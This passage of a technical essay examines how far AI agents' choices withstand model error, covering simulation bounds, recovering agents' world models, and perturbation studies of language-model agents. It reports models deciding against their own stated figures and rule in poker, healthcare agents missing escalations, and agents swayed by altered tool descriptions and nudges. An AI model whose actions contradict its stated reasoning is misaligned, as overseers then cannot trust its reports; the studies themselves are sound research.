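A policy has an action gap in every state it might reach. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) proves that if all the gaps exceed some positive minimum, the whole optimal policy stays the same for every sufficiently similar model. But a plan with thousands of states will often include a near tie between actions, which makes the tipping value for the whole policy close to zero.

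That near tie may not matter. As *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out, the smaller the gap between two action values, the more likely the agent is to pick the worse action, but the less it loses by doing so. Suppose the two estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a true gap of 0.01, the agent picks the worse action 44 per cent of the time and loses 0.004 on average. With a gap of 0.20, it almost never picks the worse action and loses 0.0005 on average. With a gap of 0.05, about the size of the errors, the average loss is larger, at 0.012. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) identifies these intermediate gaps as the damaging ones.

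For a long plan, knowing how often the agent will reach states with small gaps is therefore more useful than knowing the smallest gap. *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* (2026) similarly uses a condition that limits how much of the agent's experience falls in states where an error could change the choice.

### How the tolerable error shrinks

The action gap shows how much error in the action values is possible without changing the agent's choice. An analyst usually knows more about the error in the model's single-step predictions, and has to work out how much that error can distort the action values.

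*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) studies agents that write machine-learning programs and predict how well each would perform, because running one can take hours. The paper treats a run as a chain of H stages with a reward at the end. If the model's prediction for each stage is within a total variation distance e of the truth, each stage adds at most e to the error in the predicted distribution of final results. For rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted value is then off by at most H × e, plus any error in scoring the final result.

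Suppose each of the two pump repairs has ten stages, and the agent predicts them one by one to reach its figures of 0.70 and 0.60. The choice is safe if ten times the error per stage is less than half the gap:

10 × e < 0.05

The agent can therefore tolerate an error of only 0.005 per stage, compared with 0.05 for a single prediction of the whole repair.

The tolerance can shrink faster if the agent earns rewards along the way, because an early mistake affects every later reward. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, covers this case. It uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The effective horizon h is 1 / (1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them exactly, the lemma limits the error in the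 value of any policy:

value error ≤ e × h × (h − 1)

One factor of roughly h comes from the number of steps at which the model can go wrong, and the other from the number of rewards each mistake can affect. Errors in predicted rewards are less serious because they add up only in proportion to h. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise emphasises that the damage from next-state prediction errors grows with the square of the horizon.

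The original lemma can give impossible answers. With a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.05 per step, it allows a value error of 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to double counting. Once the model has sent some probability to the wrong state, it can't lose the same probability again. After t steps, the true and predicted distributions must still share at least (1 − e)^t of their probability. This gives a smaller limit:

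value error ≤ e × h × (h − 1) / (1 + e × (h − 1))

In the example, the limit falls from 495 to 83. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of models that reaches this limit, which proves that no smaller limit is possible in general. They also show that a policy optimised in the wrong model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice this limit.

Suppose the agent now chooses between two long-term maintenance plans, and each day the pump works is worth 1. The table shows the error per day at which the limit reaches half the gap between the plans. The ranking cannot reverse below that error.

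| Effective horizon | Plans differ by 10 per cent of the maximum total | Plans differ by 0.10 of one day's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 10 days | 0.0058 | 0.00056 |
| 100 days | 0.00053 | 0.000005 |

If one plan is better every day, its advantage grows with the horizon, and the tolerable error is roughly inversely proportional to the horizon. If the plans differ by a fixed amount, perhaps because only the first repair is different, the tolerable error is inversely proportional to the square of the horizon.

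These guarantees cover the worst possible model, so a real plan may withstand much more error. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the model, so large errors elsewhere do not affect the bound. But a better proof cannot remove the basic dependence on the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that improvements must come from how developers train the model.

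### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

An agent that searches through many policies needs a model that ranks all of them correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Write J for a policy's expected total reward. For policies π and π′, a reversal means that:

J(π) > J(π′) in the agent's model

J(π′) > J(π) in the real environment

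The paper proves that such reversals are nearly unavoidable when the agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in the same order and models in which every policy is equally good.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of its actions in each state. From any such point, there is a direction in which value rises fastest under the agent's model and a direction in which it rises fastest in reality. If these directions differ, some small step raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, so the model and reality rank the policies before and after that step in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings are the same. Reversals can occur even when only nearly optimal policies, or policies with almost no randomness, are considered.

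A short list of policies can be safe. One of the paper's examples has two states, each with one rewarded action. The first policy takes the rewarded action in both states, the second takes it in only one state, and the third never takes it. The policies rank in that order under every possible model of how the states follow one another. However, the paper found no general test for which finite lists are safe.

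The theorem does not say how much a reversal costs. The two policies might differ only in cleaning the valve 50 or 51 per cent of the time, with almost no effect on value. The paper therefore also considers reversals larger than a tolerance ε, where the model prefers one policy by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. For this to happen, the model must misjudge the value of at least one of the policies by more than ε. Setting Lobel and Parr's limit equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which no such reversal is possible:

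H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε / e)]

As before, e is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the pump's operator can accept a reversal worth up to one day's output, so ε is 1. If the model's error is 0.01 per day, the safe horizon is ½ × (2 + √400) = 11 days. Extending the horizon to 101 days, about ten times as long, would require a model a hundred times as accurate, with an error of 0.0001. The paper also gives a simpler and slightly stricter rule that the horizon should be less than √(ε / e), which is 10 days here.

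The safe horizon covers every pair of policies, including pairs the agent would never consider, and it assumes the most harmful error of a given size. The paper's small examples show how cautious this can be. With an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversal was 0.66 for two models at a distance of 0.81, and 4.35 for two at a distance of 0.64. The theorem's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. The size of the error did not predict the harm well because the harm depended on which transitions were wrong.

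### Why planners choose overvalued actions

An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value will tend to pick one whose predicted value is too high. Suppose ten repairs all have a true success rate of 0.60, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten predictions will be about 0.68 on average. With 100 repairs, it will be about 0.73. The overestimate grows because the agent is choosing among more predictions, even though the model is just as accurate.

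This also affects the tipping value. Among the ten equally good repairs, the one that looks best will lead the runner-up by about 0.027 on average. An analyst would calculate a tipping value of about 0.013 even though neither repair is better. The more alternatives an agent has searched, the less an analyst should trust the gap it reports. Long plans make this worse because the number of possible plans grows quickly with each step. Two possible actions at each of ten steps give 1,024 plans. Plans that share steps also share errors, so the effect is smaller than it would be for 1,024 independent predictions.

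Overstated values can also spread to earlier decisions, because an agent estimates the value of an action partly from the values of the states that follow it. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* notes that a clearly inferior action can therefore look best if it leads to states whose values are badly overstated. The action gap at the first step may be large even when the agent ranks the wrong action first.

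A model's accuracy on past records may not reveal the problem, because a planner can steer towards states that the records barely cover. To account for this, the survey of model-based reinforcement learning describes a second version of the simulation lemma, which adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also credits Jiang and colleagues with showing in 2015 that agents with little data should plan over a shorter horizon.

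Lee and colleagues show that a model can lead an agent to the wrong choice every time. For example, two programs might each produce a log with one entry for whether the program succeeded and ten irrelevant progress entries. Program 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of its progress entries are positive. Program 2 succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of its progress entries are positive. A model that fits a single rate to each program's whole log will estimate 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2. An agent using this model will always choose program 2, and so will succeed 30 per cent of the time instead of 80. If the same model were fitted only to the success entry, the agent would choose program 1.

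Their experiments suggest that weak predictions harm a search. When they stopped running candidate programs and used a fast selector that was correct on 56 per cent of pairs, the final scores of all three agents they tested fell. They then trained a model on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run, to predict only which of the two would score higher. It was correct on 79.4 per cent of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for general-purpose language models. Considering more candidates does little to make up for low accuracy. In an idealised calculation, a judge that is right 61.5 per cent of the time needs 907 candidates to match one that is right 79.4 per cent of the time and has only eight.

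## Agents whose internal model cannot be read

All the calculations so far start from the agent's probabilities, such as the pump agent's 0.70 and 0.60. An agent built on a language model produces text or commands, which don't normally show these probabilities. An analyst can try to infer them from the agent's behaviour or ask the agent to state them. Many researchers instead change the agent's input and count how often its choices or results change.

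### Bounds from the agent's behaviour

Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who sees an agent's actions and their results during training but cannot see its internal model. They assume the agent is grounded, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every action in the training environment. This assumption might be reasonable for an agent that learned there by trial and error. The observer then has to predict what the agent will do after something changes.

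The observer can rule out an action if some other action has a higher expected utility under every model that fits the training data, meaning the lowest possible preference gap between the two actions is above zero. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action is left.

The medical AI described earlier, whose new patients take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, shows how little the training behaviour may reveal. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Among them, treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time. The drug makes no difference to such patients, so the agent's model must predict the same results for them. But nobody has observed how the other 60 per cent would respond at the new level, and the model could predict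 anything from complete failure to complete success. The possible success rates are:

treatment 1: from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00

treatment 0: from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80

The preference gap could therefore be as low as 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and as low as 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even though the agent's model was exactly right about everything in training. Manski's bounds use the same reasoning.

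Their first theorem turns this into a general test. In the simplest case, the agent knows nothing else about the patient and the treatment does not affect blood pressure. Let p be the share of training cases that were already at the new level, and let r₁ and r₀ be the success rates of the two treatments among those cases. The lowest possible gap is:

p × r₁ − (p × r₀ + 1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than 1 / (1 + r₁ − r₀). For the medical AI, r₁ − r₀ is 0.5, so more than two thirds of the training patients would have needed the new blood pressure. For a gap of 0.10, like the pump agent's, the share would have to exceed 91 per cent. If the test fails, there are always two models that fit all the training data but imply different best actions, so more data of the same kind would not help.

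Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumption of grounding. If the agent's probabilities can be wrong by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the lowest gaps fall from −0.40 and −0.80 to −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated the new figures by drawing random distributions within that distance, which can miss the worst case. The exact minimums are −0.60 and −0.90.

An observer's prediction can also have a tipping value, although Bellot and colleagues do not define one. Suppose 80 per cent of the training patients already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. The lowest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 would then be 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. An error of e in the agent's probabilities for each treatment could lower this gap by 2e, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 as long as e was below the tipping value of 0.10. The original example has no tipping value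 because the observer cannot predict the choice even with no error.

Other assumptions produce different bounds for the same medical AI:

| What the observer knows | Lowest gap for treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap for treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model was exactly right in training | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| It was right to within a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a related goal, which it meets in at least 90 per cent of the cases that meet the intended one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
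| The cause of the change is unknown, but 90 per cent of the new patients have the relevant blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something has changed in how blood pressure arises, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The last row follows from a theorem about unspecified shifts. Suppose a hospital tells the agent only that blood pressure has different causes in its patients than in the training data. The agent could interpret this in many ways, so the gap could be as low as −1, its minimum, whatever the agent did in training. More testing in the old environment would not let the observer rule out any action. Information about the new patients can narrow the range, as the fourth row shows, and so can observing the agent in several environments.

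These bounds describe the observer's uncertainty about the agent's model, not the agent's error about the world. The medical AI has one model and therefore one preference gap. If that gap is 0.60, as in one of the two models that Bellot and colleagues construct, the agent chooses treatment 1, and by the half-gap rule its choice can withstand an error of up to 0.30 in each success rate. If the gap is −0.40, as in the other model, the agent chooses treatment 0, and the tipping value is 0.20. The observer cannot tell which model the agent has. With the pump agent, by contrast, we know the model exactly but not whether it is right about the world.

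The two kinds of uncertainty are still connected, because the training data determine neither the agent's model nor how the world works at the new blood pressure. The true gap could therefore lie anywhere in the same range as the agent's. If the agent's gap were 0.60 and the true one −0.40, the agent would have made no errors in training but would choose the wrong treatment for the new patients. Its predicted gap would be wrong by 1.00, more than three times the error of 0.30 that it could withstand in each success rate.

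### Recovering a model from many choices

A tester learns more by giving an agent goals than by only watching it. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a tester can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from the choices of any agent that is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals. The tester doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings.

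The method relies on forced choices. Suppose the tester asks the pump agent to attempt repair A ten times and to choose between two goals, finishing with at most six successes or with more than six. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals. If its model gives repair A a 0.70 chance of success, the probability of more than six successes is 0.65, so it chooses that goal. The tester then moves the dividing line to seven. The probability of at most seven successes is 0.62, so the agent switches to the lower goal. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.70 for the chance of success in the agent's model. For repair B, with a 0.60 chance of success, the agent would switch at six.

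The estimate improves as the goals get longer. Let p be the true probability, n the number of steps in the longest goal the agent can handle, and δ the failure rate, meaning that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error is then limited by:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the failure rate is 0.1 and the tester wants to estimate both of the pump's success rates to within 0.05, the tipping value for the choice between them. The agent would have to handle goals of about 215 steps. Even then, the method could miss rare outcomes. If repair A bursts the pipe 5 times in 1,000, the formula allows an error of about 7 in 1,000, so the recovered model could put the chance of a burst at zero. At that frequency, a burst with a utility of −20 would cancel the agent's entire preference gap.

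The choices of an agent that plans only one step ahead reveal nothing about the individual probabilities in its model. If the pump agent chooses repair A over repair B, it might assign them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, or of 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can learn more about the probabilities from a one-step agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

The proof also requires a finite environment whose rules never change, in which the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The recovered models were still fairly accurate as long as the agents did well on average, and the error fell as the goals got longer, at roughly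 the rate the formula predicts. But 20 states are very few compared with the number of situations a language-model agent meets on the web.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state. For the random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, and the error limit is looser. With a failure rate of 0.1, recovering the pump's success rates to within 0.05 would take goals of about 430 steps. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

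Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does well in the real environment, so the probabilities their method recovers must be close to the true ones and cannot expose a serious error in the agent's model. They also describe a version that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own probabilities, which an analyst needs to find a tipping value.

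Neither version would show which of two possible models the medical AI has. The models agree on every probability in the training environment, and an agent can pursue goals successfully within one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains an earlier result that does recover causes, for agents that choose well after many different changes to the environment. The tester combines these changes in varying proportions and records the mixture at which the agent's decision switches. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policy, the error in the recovered model is proportional to the shortfall. The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's action does not alter the environment, such as labelling an image, so it does not cover repairing a pump.

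### Asking the agent for its estimates

A simpler approach is to ask the agent how likely each action is to succeed. If it answers 0.70 and 0.60, the tipping value is 0.05. The calculation is useful only if the agent's choice follows from the numbers it gives.

Wang (2026) tested this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. The choice depends on the player's equity, the chance of winning the hand, and on the pot odds, the chance of winning needed for a call to break even. Wang asked the agents to state both numbers, repeat a rule and announce a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

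In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The rule is to raise whenever equity is above 0.217. An analyst using these figures would calculate that the agent's equity estimate could be 0.20 too high before raising stopped being the right choice, and would conclude that the decision was robust. But the agent called, explaining that its hand was only of "marginal strength" against several opponents.

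This was not an isolated case. Wang compared 1,928 of Haiku's decisions with the same rule applied to an equity calculated by simulation. In 653 of the decisions that differed, the agent had stated all the information needed to find the cause:

| Cause of the difference | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity was wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8 per cent | 51.5 per cent |
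| Decision contradicted the agent's own figures and rule | 33.4 per cent | 8.4 per cent |
| Equity was close to a threshold | 28.8 per cent | 40.1 per cent |

When Haiku contradicted its own figures, it made the more cautious choice 99.5 per cent of the time. Its stated equity in these cases was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so they were not close calls. An agent that could not compare two numbers would have made mistakes in both directions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without judging the quality of the hand, cut such contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of its decisions.

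The agent may be reasoning badly from its own estimates, or its choice may also reflect factors that the stated equity leaves out, such as the difficulty of playing a weak hand against several opponents. In either case, a tipping value calculated from the stated numbers would be wrong, because it assumes a decision rule the agent is not following. Contradictions made up 11.3 per cent of Haiku's readable decisions, but only 3.1 per cent of those made by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

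The agents almost always carried out the decision they announced. Haiku's action differed from its announcement 0.7 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's 1.4 per cent. Wang could establish this only by asking for the decision on a separate, labelled line. When software tried to extract Haiku's decision from its prose, the apparent rate of contradiction rose to 26 per cent, mostly because the software mistook options the agent had mentioned and rejected for its decision. An analyst who asks for probabilities should therefore request them in a fixed format.

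An agent that follows its own estimates may still have poor ones. Haiku's stated equity was within 0.15 of the simulated value in 69 per cent of decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's in 64 per cent. If the pump agent's estimates were as unreliable, a tipping value of 0.05 would be little reassurance, although a proper comparison would need a record of that agent's past errors.

Asking the agent how confident it is does not solve the problem. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked five small language models to state their confidence in each decision. Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The probability that a model was less confident in a randomly chosen wrong decision than in a randomly chosen right one ranged from 48 to 77 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

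### Changing the input and counting the effects

Perturbation tests, like the earlier one that reworded moral dilemmas, do not require knowing what the agent's model contains. The tester changes the input and compares the agent's results before and after. The flip rate is the share of choices that change.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a collection of work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a collection of tasks that involve using ordinary software applications. The researchers altered the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier in the task, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. In each place they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced a mistake, giving 12 kinds of change. Every altered task kept the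 same goal and could still be solved, sometimes by asking the user for the missing information.

| Model | APEX-Agents score, original and altered | Relative loss | Toolathlon score, original and altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 and 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 and 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 and 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 and 28.3 | 11.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 and 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 and 23.0 | 28.1% |
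| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 and 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 and 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 and 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 and 18.4 | 26.4% |

The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models the link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. A model's ranking on one collection barely predicted its ranking on the other. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

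The losses measure how far the score fell, not how many choices changed. An agent may choose differently after a change and still succeed, or take the same action and fail because a tool no longer works as described. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 13 tasks whose original versions it had completed. In 27 of these runs, the agent never mentioned in its written reasoning that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its input.

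In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave 14 language models a game that psychologists had already used with people, and counted the models' choices directly. The player chooses between baskets of prizes, some worth more than others, and can pay to reveal what a basket contains. In some rounds, the player could accept one basket as a default at the start. People chose this basket 51 per cent of the time when it was not the default and 88 per cent when it was. Several models, including GPT-4o and o3 Mini, accepted the default every time. Stronger models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people.

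The amount of reasoning also affected the results. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99 per cent of the time. With medium reasoning, it accepted the default less often than people did, but cost about 100 times as much to run. A flip rate therefore describes a model at a particular reasoning setting, and an operator who turns down the reasoning to save money may be running a much more suggestible agent than the one tested.

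The effects also appear outside laboratory games. The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments in which agents based on 17 models shopped on a realistic website. Product order, prices, ratings and simple nudges all strongly affected what the agents bought, but affected people far less.

### Why a flip rate is not a tolerance for model error

An agent may be right to change its choice. In the prize game, the default was the basket with the most prizes, so it was often a good choice. When the game offered this default, people's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. An agent with a perfect model of the game would also have changed some of its choices. In other rounds the game suggested a basket at random, and the models that followed these suggestions most readily gained little from them.

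An unchanged choice may also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 fictional healthcare scenarios in which an agent has to answer a request, ask for more information, decline, or escalate the case to a human. They prepared each scenario in two slightly different forms, and each form in a clean version and four altered ones, which makes 400 cases in all. The right action often depends on the version. For example, the agent should process a routine request for thyroid medicine, ask a question if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient then reports symptoms of an overactive thyroid. The table shows how often three of the five models chose an acceptable action:

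| Model | Clean | Missing fact | Outdated summary | Conflicting information | Late warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Qwen3-1.7B answered 91 per cent of the requests it should have escalated. It would have a low flip rate because it ignored the new information. Gemma-3-4B tended to ask questions in every kind of case, so it did better when a fact was missing than when none was. The five models missed between 32 and 97 per cent of necessary escalations. One author decided which actions were acceptable, without review by clinicians, and the largest model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current models.

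Even if every change of choice were a mistake, an analyst could not calculate the tipping value from the flip rate alone. Suppose that rewording a request shifts one agent's preference gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that its original gap is 0.10. The choice flips when the shift is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 2.3 per cent of the time. A second agent has a gap of only 0.02, but rewording shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its flip rate is also 2.3 per cent. Yet the first agent can tolerate an error of 0.05 in each prediction and the second only 0.01. The analyst would also need to know how far each edit moves the agent's probabilities, which a language model does not display.

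The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Xu and colleagues compared changes to the tools available to one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool lowered the model's success rate by 5.3 percentage points and adding a fake one lowered it by 4.3, but rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 21.1. They suggest that an agent can notice a missing tool and work around it, whereas a false description produces no error message. The groups were small and contained different tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but ranking the changes by how many words or tools were altered would clearly have given the wrong order.

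*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, by Frey and Ethayarajh, measures in bits how much changes in presentation influence AI agents, and applies the method to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. This common scale allows comparisons between different kinds of change and between models. It measures an agent's response to how people present the options, not the accuracy of the agent's predictions.

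This kind of perturbation test would miss some model errors. If the pump agent learned from confounded repair records, rewording the request would not correct its biased success rates, so it could choose repair A under every wording even though A is the wrong repair.

A perturbation test could come closer to measuring a tipping value if the tester changed a stated probability in small steps. Suppose the agent reads that repair A worked in 70 of the last 100 attempts and repair B in 60. The tester repeats the request with 69 successes for repair A, then 68, and so on, running each version several times because a language model's answers can vary. An agent that simply chose the repair with the higher recorded success rate would switch to repair B when the figure for repair A fell below 60. An agent that switched at 66 would have changed its decision after a fall of only four points, perhaps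 because it had other reasons to prefer repair B. An agent that never switched would not be using the records at all.

This test is modelled on the forced choices that Richens and colleagues use, and neither AgentPerturb nor the healthcare and nudge studies include it. The agent would not have to state any probabilities, and the test would measure its actual choice. But the test could reveal the agent's tolerance only for errors in the quantities that the tester thought to vary, so it would not detect the effect of a burst pipe that appeared in neither the records nor the request.

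## How to read and calibrate the numbers

An operator can't tell from a tipping value of 0.05 alone whether to trust the pump agent's choice. The operator also needs to know how often the agent's predictions are wrong by 0.05 or more. Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem with the E-value almost since VanderWeele and Ding introduced it in 2017, and most of their arguments also apply to a fragility score for agents.

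### The dispute over the E-value

*Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) estimates that raising an air pollutant from 5 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre multiplies the death rate by 1.089. The E-value is 1.40, but judging whether a confounder that strong exists requires knowledge of pollution and health that the formula doesn't provide.

In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) worried that because software produces E-values automatically, researchers may report the number without thinking hard about confounding. Even a large E-value gives little assurance if dozens of unknown confounders act together, and it does not cover other kinds of bias. They recommended examining how well each study handled the known confounders, discussing what else might be missing,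 and making causal claims cautiously.

*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers from before 2019 that reported a total of 516 E-values. Only 19 of the papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounding expected in their field, and only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened a main finding. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding was likely to affect the result, and 1.82 where they thought it unlikely. If E-values had guided these judgements, they should have been higher where researchers dismissed confounding.

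In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) replied that the E-values for the confidence limits did differ in the expected direction, with medians of 1.28 and 1.49, although 33 of the 87 papers had left them out. They were more troubled by papers without E-values. Blum and colleagues had compared 69 of the papers with papers from the same journal issues that didn't report E-values, and 52 of those never mentioned unmeasured confounding. But 44 of the 69 papers with E-values concluded that confounding was unlikely to matter. VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that researchers leave out small E-values, and they want journals to require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study that makes causal claims.

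Some published studies misinterpret these numbers. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) took an E-value of 2.38 to mean that an unmeasured confounder would have to be 2.38 times stronger than the measured ones. The 2.38 is a risk ratio for the unmeasured confounder's association with the exposure and the outcome, after adjusting for the measured confounders. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, treats E-values above 1.25 as a sign of causation, but a risk ratio of only 1.05 is enough to pass that cut-off. *Unmet need for family planning among adolescent girls and young women* found no significant association and describes that result as insensitive to hidden bias, but a Rosenbaum's Gamma of 1.10 was enough to change the conclusion, which is a sign of fragility.

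A more basic objection is that the E-value adds no information, because anyone who knows the risk ratio can calculate it. Ding calls this partially true in *A First Course in Causal Inference*. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) concede in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* that it adds no information, but they defend the change of scale. They compare two studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would find them about equally convincing. However, the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders with risk ratios of 1.49 are much rarer than those with risk ratios of 1.24.

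Experts may find probabilities easier to estimate than risk ratios. Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, asks the analyst for the highest and lowest probability of the outcome in any group defined by the treatment and the confounder. In data on smoking and deaths from all causes, the observed risk ratio is 1.28. If the two probabilities were 0.34 and 0.05, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.89. But the method puts no limit on the confounder's link with the treatment, so its range always includes 1 (no effect) and it can never show that a finding is safe from confounding.

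Both sides agree that no E-value is large or small in itself. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that an E-value of 2 is stronger evidence when the outcome is death from any cause than when it is suicide, because suicide has known risk factors with risk ratios of 5 or even 10. The E-value also depends on which exposure levels are compared. A study of body weight will usually get a larger E-value by comparing 300 pounds with 80 than by comparing 170 with 169.

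They also accept that several confounders together could reach a large E-value. For example, a rich, healthy young person in a safe country might well have a fifth of the risk of death of a poor, frail old person in a country at war. They answer that a study missing so many important variables can't support a causal conclusion, whatever its E-value.

The measured strength of even a single confounder depends on how its values are grouped. VanderWeele and colleagues construct a confounder that can be any whole number from zero up. Its association with the exposure is infinite and its risk ratio with the outcome is 55.6, because both measures compare the most extreme values. If the analyst groups the values into five categories, the risk ratios fall to 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for those categories still gives an estimate within 1 per cent of the true value.

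### Which objections apply to agents

The pump's tipping value is half the preference gap, so the objection about information applies fully to it. The value is calculated from the agent's own predictions and is therefore no evidence that they are right. The defence of the change of scale also applies, because few operators could work out in their heads that a gap of 0.10 between two ten-stage repairs leaves room for an error of only 0.005 per stage.

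Automation may be a bigger problem for agents than for researchers. A paper contains a handful of E-values, but software could attach a tipping value to every action an agent takes, and nobody would have time to consider what each one meant. A developer could also publish only the tipping values for decisions with wide margins. Small mistakes can also add up, as weak confounders can. Five separate mistakes that each lower repair A's prospects by 0.01 and raise repair B's by 0.01 are enough to produce a tie.

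An agent's operator can measure how wrong the agent tends to be, because the agent makes many predictions and the operator learns the outcome of some of them. This is an advantage over published studies, where a hidden confounder usually stays hidden and nobody finds out how strong it was.

### Benchmarking against measured covariates

Calibration means comparing a tipping value with errors of known size. Researchers who can't measure a hidden confounder often use the recorded covariates as a benchmark. Ding describes how to do this for E-values. The analyst pretends that one covariate was never recorded, calculates its risk ratios with the treatment and the outcome given the other covariates, and repeats this for each covariate. If none of them is strong enough to explain away the finding, a hidden confounder would have to be stronger than any recorded covariate to do so.

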